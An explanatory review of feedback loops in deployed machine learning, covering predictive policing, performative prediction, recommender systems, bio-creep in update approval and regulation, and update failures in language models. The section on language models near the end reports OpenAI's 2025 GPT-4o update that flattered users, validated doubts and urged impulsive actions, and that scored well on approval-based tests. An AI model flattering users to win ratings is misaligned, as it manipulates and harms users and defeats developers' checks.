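Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because a national health survey gives an estimate of drug use that doesn't depend on the police. They applied the survey's rates to a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, even though estimated drug use was about the same for both groups.

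That disparity came from the historical records, before any feedback. To test the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed in each targeted location by 20% and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted a steadily larger gap between targeted and other locations than it did in a run without the extra crimes. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the feedback effect but not its size in a real city.

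Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs where they live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), which Lum co-wrote for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replies that the feedback result doesn't depend on where drug use happens. Even representative records become unrepresentative once patrols go where the forecasts send them and find more crime there. This answers the objections as they apply to the feedback result, but the estimate that Black residents would be targeted twice as often still depends on the survey-based map.

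Ensign and colleagues put the same Oakland data into their urn. They estimated 3.69 daily drug-use incidents in the district with the most police records, 2.82 in the district with the second most and 2.36 in a district picked at random. The historical records were much more lopsided, with 609, 379 and 7 incidents. If patrols were proportional to crime, the top district would get 56.7% of them when paired with the second district and 61.0% when paired with the random one. They gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per day and ran the urn for 1,000 days. When only police discoveries counted, the urn converged to sending every patrol to the top district in both pairings.

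Reports from residents reduce the error, because people can call the police even when no patrol is nearby. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both track true crime, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the top district about 60% of patrols when it has 56.7% of the crime, and about 66% when it has 61.0%. They also simulated the PredPol algorithm, retraining it daily on the previous 180 days. Without a correction, its forecasts varied wildly between one-year runs. When they filtered the discoveries by patrol share before the algorithm received them, the forecasts fluctuated around the right ratio, though noisily. A department could apply this filter without access to the vendor's code.

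### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no sign that an algorithm's forecasts changed the ethnic mix of arrests. It analysed a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers got a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled them when they had time. The map came at random from either the algorithm or the division's own crime analyst, and the officers didn't know which.

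The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70). Total arrests were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. Inside the target boxes, arrests roughly doubled, but more crime also happened in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per crime didn't differ significantly in two divisions, and in the third they fell from 14.9% to 8.5%.

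This is good evidence about the immediate effect of replacing an analyst's map with an algorithm's, but it is not much evidence about the feedback loop in the urn model. The algorithm used burglaries and car crimes, mostly reported by the public, rather than arrests or drug offences discovered by officers. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated in the same streets, so any bias that built up in the crime records over the months would have affected both. Nor does the comparison show whether the analysts' maps were fair to begin with. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, were co-founders and directors of PredPol. They too limit the result to this kind of data, and say pessimism may be warranted for software that forecasts arrests or crimes that police have discretion over.

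Patrol counts may reveal a disparity that the ethnic mix of arrests does not. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that Latino residents of Indianapolis would have experienced two to four times as much patrolling as white residents.

### Accuracy and use up to 2026

Evidence that predictive policing software reduces crime is weaker in stricter tests. Brantingham and colleagues report that in Los Angeles, at average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a July 2026 review, contrasts before-and-after figures with more rigorous trials. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones of Atlanta after a PredPol pilot in 2013, but a randomised trial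 by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

Acting on a crime forecast can change the outcome, which makes the forecast's accuracy hard to measure and the feedback loop hard to see. When police visit a predicted location and no crime happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or the visit may have deterred the crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) therefore excludes every location an officer visited. This requires patrol data, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough of it. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), The Markup reports that 0.1% of the software's burglary predictions there were successful. A Plainfield police captain said the department rarely used the software, if at all, and eventually got rid of it. Low use made the test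 cleaner because patrols had little chance to alter the outcomes. However, the Plainfield results can't show what happens when a department follows the forecasts closely.

Police forces still use predictive systems, some of which now draw on much more than past crimes. Techdirt relayed a report by the news site 404 Media in September 2026 that predictive policing units in the US Border Patrol analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the results of those stops became training data, the loop would apply to individuals, because police searches can only find something on people they have stopped. Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* describes a database that the council and local police force in Bristol, England, started in 2016. It holds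 data on close to half a million people, including mental health records and housing status.

Independent evaluation hasn't kept up. One speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) called for an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration to assess the costs and benefits of policing technology, and another warned against large, unreliable data sets. Much of the work on long-term behaviour still relies on simulation, including Semsar's (2026) comparison of predictive systems in Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*.

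### Predictions that change what they predict

A patrol that deters crime does more than select what police observe, because it changes what happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In ordinary machine learning, a team looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model in use, so they write it as D(θ). A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that result from its own deployment:

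PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

At each step, a team that keeps retraining finds the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous model, D(θₜ), and deploys them as θₜ₊₁. This does not minimise the quantity above. The process settles if the current model is already the best fit to the data produced under it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable".

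Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers default when the bank charges its standard interest rate. The bank then raises the interest rate in line with predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. The first model, trained on the old loans, predicts 10%.

| Model | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
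| 1 | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 0.130 |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% | 2.5 points | 0.145 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% | 1.25 points | 0.153 |
| Stable point | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.160 |

As defaults rise from 15% to 20%, a monitor of the gap between predicted and actual defaults would show steady improvement, because retraining removes the gap by predicting the extra defaults that the higher interest rates cause. The mean squared error, which compares each prediction with 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, does get worse, because an outcome with a 20% chance is harder to predict than one with a 10% chance. A model that predicted no defaults would keep everyone on the standard rate. Its predictions would always be 10 percentage points too low, but its mean squared error would be only 0.100.

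Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if they were piles of earth. Strong convexity, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upward on either side of its minimum. Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change a little. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If

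ε < γ/β

that factor is below 1, so retraining from any starting point converges to the same stable model. In the bank example, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so every round halves the gap. If each predicted point added 1.1 points of defaults instead, the gap would grow by 10% a round until predictions hit 100%.

Retraining may not settle if any of these conditions fails. If all users of a navigation app avoid any road it forecasts to be busy, a forecast of heavy traffic empties the road, the next model learns that the road is clear, and everyone comes back. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this, in which the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast and the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Such a swing would be easy to spot, unlike the slow approach to a bad stable point in the bank example.

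Later work has extended the stability guarantees, but a stable model can still perform badly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends them to common losses that don't satisfy the original convexity condition. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that algorithms which keep adjusting their forecasts to match outcomes naturally tend towards a stable model, which need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close when predictions have little effect on the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin. In its example, retraining converges to that model whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The team would see its updates shrink and might reasonably conclude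 that the system had matured.

### Recommendations to people whose tastes stay the same

Recommender systems, which choose the films, songs or posts that people see, can have both loops. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt isolated selection by simulating 100 users whose tastes never changed. At every step, each user picked one item, influenced by its rank in the system's recommendations and by their own partial knowledge of what they would like. One version of the system trained once, halfway through the 100 steps, while the other retrained at every step after the tenth, using all the choices so far.

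Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number either had picked. They compared the results with those from an ideal platform that knew everyone's true tastes. After a single training, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, their choices became more alike than their tastes warranted, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in how much they liked what they chose. This happened with all four realistic methods tested, including popularity rankings and matrix factorisation, which infers tastes from patterns across users. The users who got the least value from the recommendations were generally those whose choices had converged the most, so an average over all users would have understated the harm.

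Testing on held-out data, the usual check before an update, can favour models that keep the loop going. Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally, but the service has mostly offered jazz, so 90% of the listener's recorded choices are jazz. A new model that always recommends jazz will match 90% of the held-out choices, while one that recommends each genre half the time will match 50%. Chaney and colleagues note that such tests are biased towards systems similar to the one that produced the data. A team could therefore reject a model for its lower score when that model would have broken the loop.

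In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data made users' choices less alike and more useful to them. This method closely resembles the correction for patrols, but it accounts for which recommendations a user saw instead of which districts police visited. They advise platforms to record which recommendation system was in use alongside users' behaviour, because without that record nobody can later separate the system's influence from users' own behaviour.

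### Recommendations that change tastes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study the case where recommendations change what people like. They model a user's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall without limit, and the higher it is, the more likely the user is to click. In the simulation, when an item reinforces interest, a click raises the user's interest by that item's step size and a recommendation without a click lowers it. They call the process "degenerate" if the user's interests end up arbitrarily far from where they started.

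A user who starts with an interest of 1 in an item has a 73% chance of clicking on it. If the item has the largest step in the simulation, 0.01, it takes about 280 showings on average to raise the interest to 3 and the chance of a click to 95%. The click rate rises the whole time. Jiang and colleagues show that, in the long run, users are almost certain to click on whatever such a system keeps selecting. The click rate, which most platforms would use to show success, is therefore highest when the user's interests have moved furthest from their starting point.

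Jiang and colleagues ran five methods with 100 items, recommending five at a time for 5,000 steps. With every method except random selection, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items. Better predictions made this worse, as a system with constant access to the user's current interests drove them to extremes faster than standard methods that had to learn them from clicks. Adding a little random noise to that system's rankings sped this up further by exposing the user to items that were even more reinforcing, and only larger amounts of noise slowed it down.

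A steady supply of new items helped more, because it limited how often the system showed any one of them. When the pool grew in proportion to time, users' interests stopped becoming extreme under random selection and both standard learning methods. They still became extreme under the two methods with perfect information, which kept choosing the same kinds of items. A large catalogue therefore doesn't prevent the problem if the system keeps recommending the same few things.

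These results depend on how people respond to repetition. If people tire of an item they see often, their interest can settle. Jiang and colleagues derive this for a simple version of their model, in which interest stays bounded whenever exposure pulls it back towards a middle value at a moderate rate. They also note that a platform can't observe interest directly, so it would need some measure other than clicks to tell whether interest is settling.

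### What real users do

The field studies that Jiang and colleagues review give mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) analysed data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and found that the films it recommended and the films people engaged with both became less varied over time. Bakshy and colleagues (2015) separated the effect of Facebook's ranking algorithm from that of users' own choices, and found that the choices did more to create echo chambers. Flaxman and colleagues (2016) associated online services with more political polarisation between users, but also with more exposure to the side each user liked less. Three other studies of online news, published between 2016 and 2018, found evidence against echo chambers.

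The Facebook result fits Jiang and colleagues' theory, in which people's own reactions determine whether their interests become extreme and the recommender only changes the speed. A small effect at one point in time is also compatible with a larger one after many updates. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the effect of training once faded within 50 steps, while the effect of constant retraining kept growing. An experiment that compares two fixed versions of a recommender for a few weeks resembles training once, so it could find almost no effect even on a platform where the feedback loop was doing harm. To detect the slower effect, a platform could give a randomly chosen group of users recommendations that don't learn from their clicks, and compare that group with everyone else over many updates.

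## Updates approved one small loss at a time

Before a new version of a system goes live, a team usually compares it with an earlier one. If the team accepts small losses, and each approved version becomes the reference for the next, the losses can add up to a large decline over many updates. This is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials.

### Where the term comes from

When a good treatment already exists, a trial often compares a new drug with that treatment instead of a placebo. The new drug only has to be "non-inferior", meaning that if it is worse than the existing one, the difference is within a set margin. A slightly weaker drug may still be worth having if it is cheaper or safer. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, American and European regulators advise calculating the margin in two ways and using the narrower result. One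 calculation preserves a share of the existing drug's effect, typically at least half. The other is based on how much loss would be clinically acceptable given the new drug's advantages.

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials. In the worst case, if each new drug kept only half the effect of the one before, the fourth would keep a sixteenth of the original. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about heart stents and valves when manufacturers test each generation only against earlier ones.

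Flaws in a trial can speed up the decline. When participants switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups become more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch, the chance of declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A live comparison of two software versions has the same weakness if some users see both.

The proposed remedies all keep part of the comparison fixed. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends using the same high-quality comparator throughout a network of trials. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, proposes basing the margin at least partly on the comparator's original results against placebo.

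### Fixed and moving references

Suppose the classifier in the running example starts at 92% accuracy, and a new release passes if it is at most 0.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. If 25 releases each lose 0.4 points, all of them pass, and accuracy falls by 10 points to 82%. If each release is instead compared with the original 92%, with the same margin, the first release passes at 91.6%, but the second fails because its accuracy of 91.2% is 0.8 points below the original.

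A fixed reference becomes too lenient if the system improves. Suppose good updates raise the classifier's score to 96%. The fixed rule still accepts anything above 91.5%, so a single release could erase the entire gain and almost half a point more. A rule based on the previous release would block it.

A team could instead use the best version approved so far as the reference. If that version scored 96% and an update may lose at most half a point, the limit would be 95.5%, and later losses couldn't lower it. But the best measured score is partly luck, so this limit tends to be too strict when measurements are noisy. If the task gets harder, a limit based on old scores may block every update, including ones that would help. Running the reference version alongside the new one on the same cases avoids this problem.

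These examples assume that the team knows each version's exact accuracy. In practice, the result depends on whether the team must show that an update is harmful to block it or show that it is harmless to approve it. Suppose the old and new versions differ on 4% of cases, with one right and the other wrong, and the team compares them on 400 cases. The standard error of the measured difference is then one percentage point. A rule that blocks only significantly worse updates, at the usual 5% level, would catch a 0.4-point loss only about 11% of the time.

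A proper non-inferiority test requires evidence that the loss is smaller than the margin. With 400 cases, an update that changes nothing would pass only 13% of the time. The team would need about 9,900 cases for it to pass 80% of the time. Even then, an update that loses 0.4 points would pass about one time in eight, because 0.4 is inside the 0.5-point margin. If each update is compared with the last accepted version, about 200 such proposals would produce the full 10-point decline. At one proposal every five hours, the pace of the Composer coding assistant's updates, that would take six weeks.

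### Approval policies for medical software

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tested whether automatic approval rules would cause bio-creep. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting companies agree in advance on an update procedure, but did not specify one.

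Their rule for a single update uses several measures of performance. In the simulations these are sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. If mₖ is performance on measure k and εₖ is the margin for that measure, an update is acceptable when

mₖ(new) ≥ mₖ(reference) − εₖ for every k, and mₖ(new) > mₖ(reference) for at least one k

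An acceptable update must improve at least one measure without making another much worse. If there were only one measure, every acceptable update would improve it, and only statistical errors could cause a decline. With two measures, a series of trade-offs can make both worse. Suppose sensitivity and specificity both start at 80% and the margin is five points. One update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%. The next raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to 78.75%. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures from 80% to 78.75%.

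The simplest policies test each proposal against one reference at the 5% significance level. "Baseline" always uses the original version, and "Reset" uses the most recently approved one. Neither limits how many mistakes accumulate over a long series of tests.

The "Bad Approval Count" (BAC) policy compares each proposed version with every version approved so far. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any of them. If the policy makes no bad approvals, no approved version can be worse than the best earlier one by more than the margin on any measure. BAC also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 per 15-step window, which would still allow an expected two or three bad approvals over 200 steps.

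Testing against many earlier versions would normally require a stricter significance level for each comparison. BAC avoids this by gate-keeping. It compares the proposal with each approved version in turn, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. BAC can approve a bad update only if the update passes the test against the first version compared with which it is unacceptable. The chance of that mistake is no higher than the significance level of a single test, however many comparisons follow.

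BAC limits bad approvals through alpha-investing, a method that works like a budget (alpha is the usual symbol for a test's false-positive rate). Each proposal uses some of the budget, and that amount returns to the budget when the test leaves the window. A budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 15 proposals allows a false-positive rate of about 1.3% for each, compared with 5% under Baseline or Reset. If the window never ended, nothing would return to the budget, and eventually almost none would be left for new proposals.

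The "Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios" policy, or BABR, gives developers more budget when they make real progress. An approved version becomes a new benchmark if it proves better than the previous benchmark on every measure. BABR limits

expected bad approvals / (1 + expected number of new benchmarks)

With a limit of 0.2, a window with four new benchmarks allows one expected bad approval. The denominator excludes ordinary approvals because a developer could inflate their number by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other. BABR sets a similar limit on false benchmarks. The ratio is adapted from false-discovery control, which also helps teams that run many monitors at once.

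### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of five points on both measures. In the "slow decline" test, each of 200 proposals was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In the "rise and fall" test, which ran for 100 steps, proposals improved for the first 15 and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In the "growing data" test, they retrained a model on more and more patients over 40 steps. In the "large gains" test, each of 20 proposals improved both measures by four points over the current version.

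| Policy | Slow decline, specificity at the end | Rise and fall, average specificity | Growing data, average specificity | Large gains, average specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | not shown | 76.2% | 92.8% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 76.5% | 88.4% | 77.8% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 79.0% | 87.9% | 77.0% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 78.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% |
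| BABR | 78.2% | 78.6% | 85.8% | 75.7% |

Reset caused bio-creep in the slow-decline test. It approved about nine updates and lost around seven points on both measures, while BAC and BABR approved about one update each and lost less than a point on specificity. Baseline did nearly as well as they did. (Approving everything would eventually have made the software useless, so the results leave it out.)

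The ranking of the policies changed when the quality of proposed updates rose and fell. Baseline approved 42 updates, because almost anything was acceptable compared with the weak original, and it did little better than approving everything. Reset had the highest average. A company choosing between a fixed and a moving reference would therefore need to know whether its future updates would be good. BAC and BABR stayed within about half a point of the best policy in both tests, so they are safer choices when a company can't predict this.

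That safety comes with a substantial loss of performance when updates are good. In the growing-data test, BAC averaged seven points lower specificity and almost ten points lower sensitivity than approving everything. The policies ended at about the same level, so the loss came from BAC's delay in approving good updates. With a medical device, patients would have used a worse version in the meantime. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of performance. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

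### Populations that change

The guarantees for BAC and BABR assume that the population and the source of the data stay the same. Feng and colleagues tested the effect of breaking this assumption by making performance rise and fall over time. Every proposed update was worse on average than the current version. When the proposals and the current version rose and fell together, BAC made almost no mistakes. When they were out of step, bad proposals could look better for a while, and BAC approved some of them. Average specificity was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for the original version.

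Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, objects that the assumption of stable data is unlikely to hold over long periods. Doctors may come to trust or distrust an algorithm, for example, and change how they use it. Feng's alternative, "learning to approve", runs several approval strategies side by side and gives more weight to those that have worked. After each batch of labelled data, it multiplies a strategy's weight by

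exp(−λ × the strategy's average loss)

and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Here λ sets how fast the weights change. If λ is 1.6, its average value in Feng's simulations, and one strategy's loss is 0.3 while another's is 0.1, then ten rounds reduce the worse strategy's relative weight to about 4%.

The software can also decline to make a prediction, which represents something like referring the patient to a doctor and adds a fixed loss δ. If the population changes by no more than a known amount between recent batches, a suitable choice of λ keeps the expected average loss below δ + ε, where ε is again a margin. In the simulations, however, ε was 60% of δ, so the bound allowed an expected average loss of up to 1.6 times the loss from never making a prediction. An average over the whole period can also hide a decline near the end.

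Feng compared this method with fixed strategies in four simulations. Repeated tests against a baseline did well when the population was stable but badly when it shifted every time the test approved an update. A strategy built for hostile conditions did the reverse. The version of Feng's method that chose among 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four simulations.

On real data, models that were never updated also got worse. Feng trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care and then kept it locked. Its loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years of hospital records. Approving every quarterly retraining gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and Feng's method came close at about 0.08. A locked model that predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews got worse faster, with its average error rising from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. These tests used ordinary records, in which the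 models had no effect on patients or reviewers, so they don't show how Feng's method would handle a feedback loop. The method also needs correct labels for a representative sample in every round.

### Using one test set for many approvals

A frozen test set provides labels from outside the feedback loop, but it becomes less reliable each time a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a team tests 100 candidate updates on the same 10,000 cases, and each differs from the current version on 4% of them. The standard error of the measured difference is 0.2 percentage points. If every candidate is really 0.4 points worse and their sampling errors are independent, the one that scores best will still look about 0.1 points better than the current version. Real candidates often resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller. But developers also learn from each result what scores well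 on the test set, which makes later results more misleading.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit this by telling the developer only whether each update passed. Each answer can lead to one of two next updates, so T tests allow for 2ᵀ − 1 possible updates. A standard correction divides the allowed error rate among all of them. With ten tests, a total error rate of 5% leaves about 0.005% for each of the 1,023 possible updates. With 25 tests, there are more than 33 million possible updates, and hardly any update could pass.

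Feng and colleagues make the correction less severe by passing an approved update's share of the error rate on to later tests. A developer who expects every update to pass can assign the full 5% to the first test and carry it forward after each approval, but the series of tests then ends at the first failure. Their more advanced methods also account for successive versions tending to make the same mistakes, which makes their test results less independent. In their experiments, these methods kept the error rate under control and approved substantially more good updates than the standard correction. All of the methods assume that the test set still represents the people who use the system, and no correction for reuse can fix an outdated test set.

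### Drift detectors with a rolling window

A drift detector that compares this month's data with last month's has the same fault as Reset. The population stability index, for example, has a usual alert limit of 0.2. For a normally distributed measure whose average moves by d standard deviations while its spread stays the same, the index is about d². A shift of 0.1 standard deviations a month therefore gives an index of about 0.01 each month. After two years the average has moved 2.4 standard deviations from where it started, but each monthly index is still about 0.01.

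If the first month were kept as a fixed reference, the index would reach about 0.25 in the sixth month and raise an alarm. The rolling reference would raise one only if the data moved by about 0.45 standard deviations in a single month.

Retraining can turn a fixed reference into a moving one without anyone deciding to do so. If a system retrains every week and its detector uses the latest training data as the reference, the reference is never more than about a week old. Also comparing new data with a sample kept from the original release would reveal the total change, although seasonal or harmless shifts would set off alarms too. Someone could also cause a gradual decline on purpose.

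### What the FDA requires

The FDA's 2019 proposal has become the "predetermined change control plan". A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

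An authorised plan is binding, although the guidance isn't. In the December 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA asks for acceptance criteria set in advance and treats a failure to meet them as a possible deviation from the plan. A device that deviates is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under American law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. How well this prevents bio-creep depends on the criteria. A plan that requires sensitivity of at least 87% for every version sets a fixed reference, but one that lets each version be slightly worse than the last would allow the decline in the classifier example.

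US law fixes the reference for one kind of comparison. Many medical devices reach the market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the maker of a new device must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Gradual losses from those changes therefore can't lower the standard for competing devices. However, an updated version can serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a new application, so the reference can still move later.

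### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes to a learning system if the provider specified them at the first assessment. This exemption works much like an American change control plan. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life.

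Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk requirements, including Article 15, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The start date for monitoring is less clear. Article 72 isn't listed in the postponement, so it falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws, lists it as applying to some product systems since then. But Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among those postponed. The European Union has also dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template so that providers can design their own monitoring systems.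 Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether a self-updating system stays exempt may depend on which earlier version it is compared with. A hundred small updates could each look insignificant compared with the version before, even if the latest version differs greatly from the one on the market when the rules started to apply.

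## What has been seen in language models and agents

The evidence so far comes mostly from theory, simulations and small models. For widely used language models, the best public evidence is companies' own reports of updates that went wrong. In these cases, developers changed the system and their checks showed little or nothing wrong.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks before release.

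OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in a single model. This update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on testing by staff, and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. The automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that people liked the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new training rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do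 well on that measure. None of the release tests measured sycophancy itself. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the full release, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Tighter limits on the existing measures would not have helped, because those measures looked good. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

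### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that the company was slow to find. They were in the servers and software that run its Claude models, not in the models' weights. On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. Software changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could discard the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% on 31 August.

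Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, but the evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says it depended too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on the live system, where they can catch routing errors that a test sent straight to a correctly configured server would miss.

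Users noticed the problem first, but their reports in early August looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic started investigating only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling out the fix on 18 September. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed community reports with helping it isolate the bugs.

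The running example shows how an average can hide a fault like this. Suppose the classifier had the same routing fault, and misrouted messages were 20 percentage points less likely to get the right label. Overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points if 0.8% of messages were misrouted, and by 3.2 points if 16% were. Even if the larger drop lasted all week, the alert at 4.1 points below 92% would have less than a one-in-three chance of going off.

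Some users got poor answers much more often than the average showed, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the coding assistant to three product changes. As before, the underlying models had not changed.

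| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default amount of reasoning cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic knowingly accepted the first loss. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence in exchange for much shorter waits, the kind of small loss that a non-inferiority margin allows. Users disagreed with the trade, and Anthropic reversed it.

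The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. The instruction to write shorter answers had passed several weeks of testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

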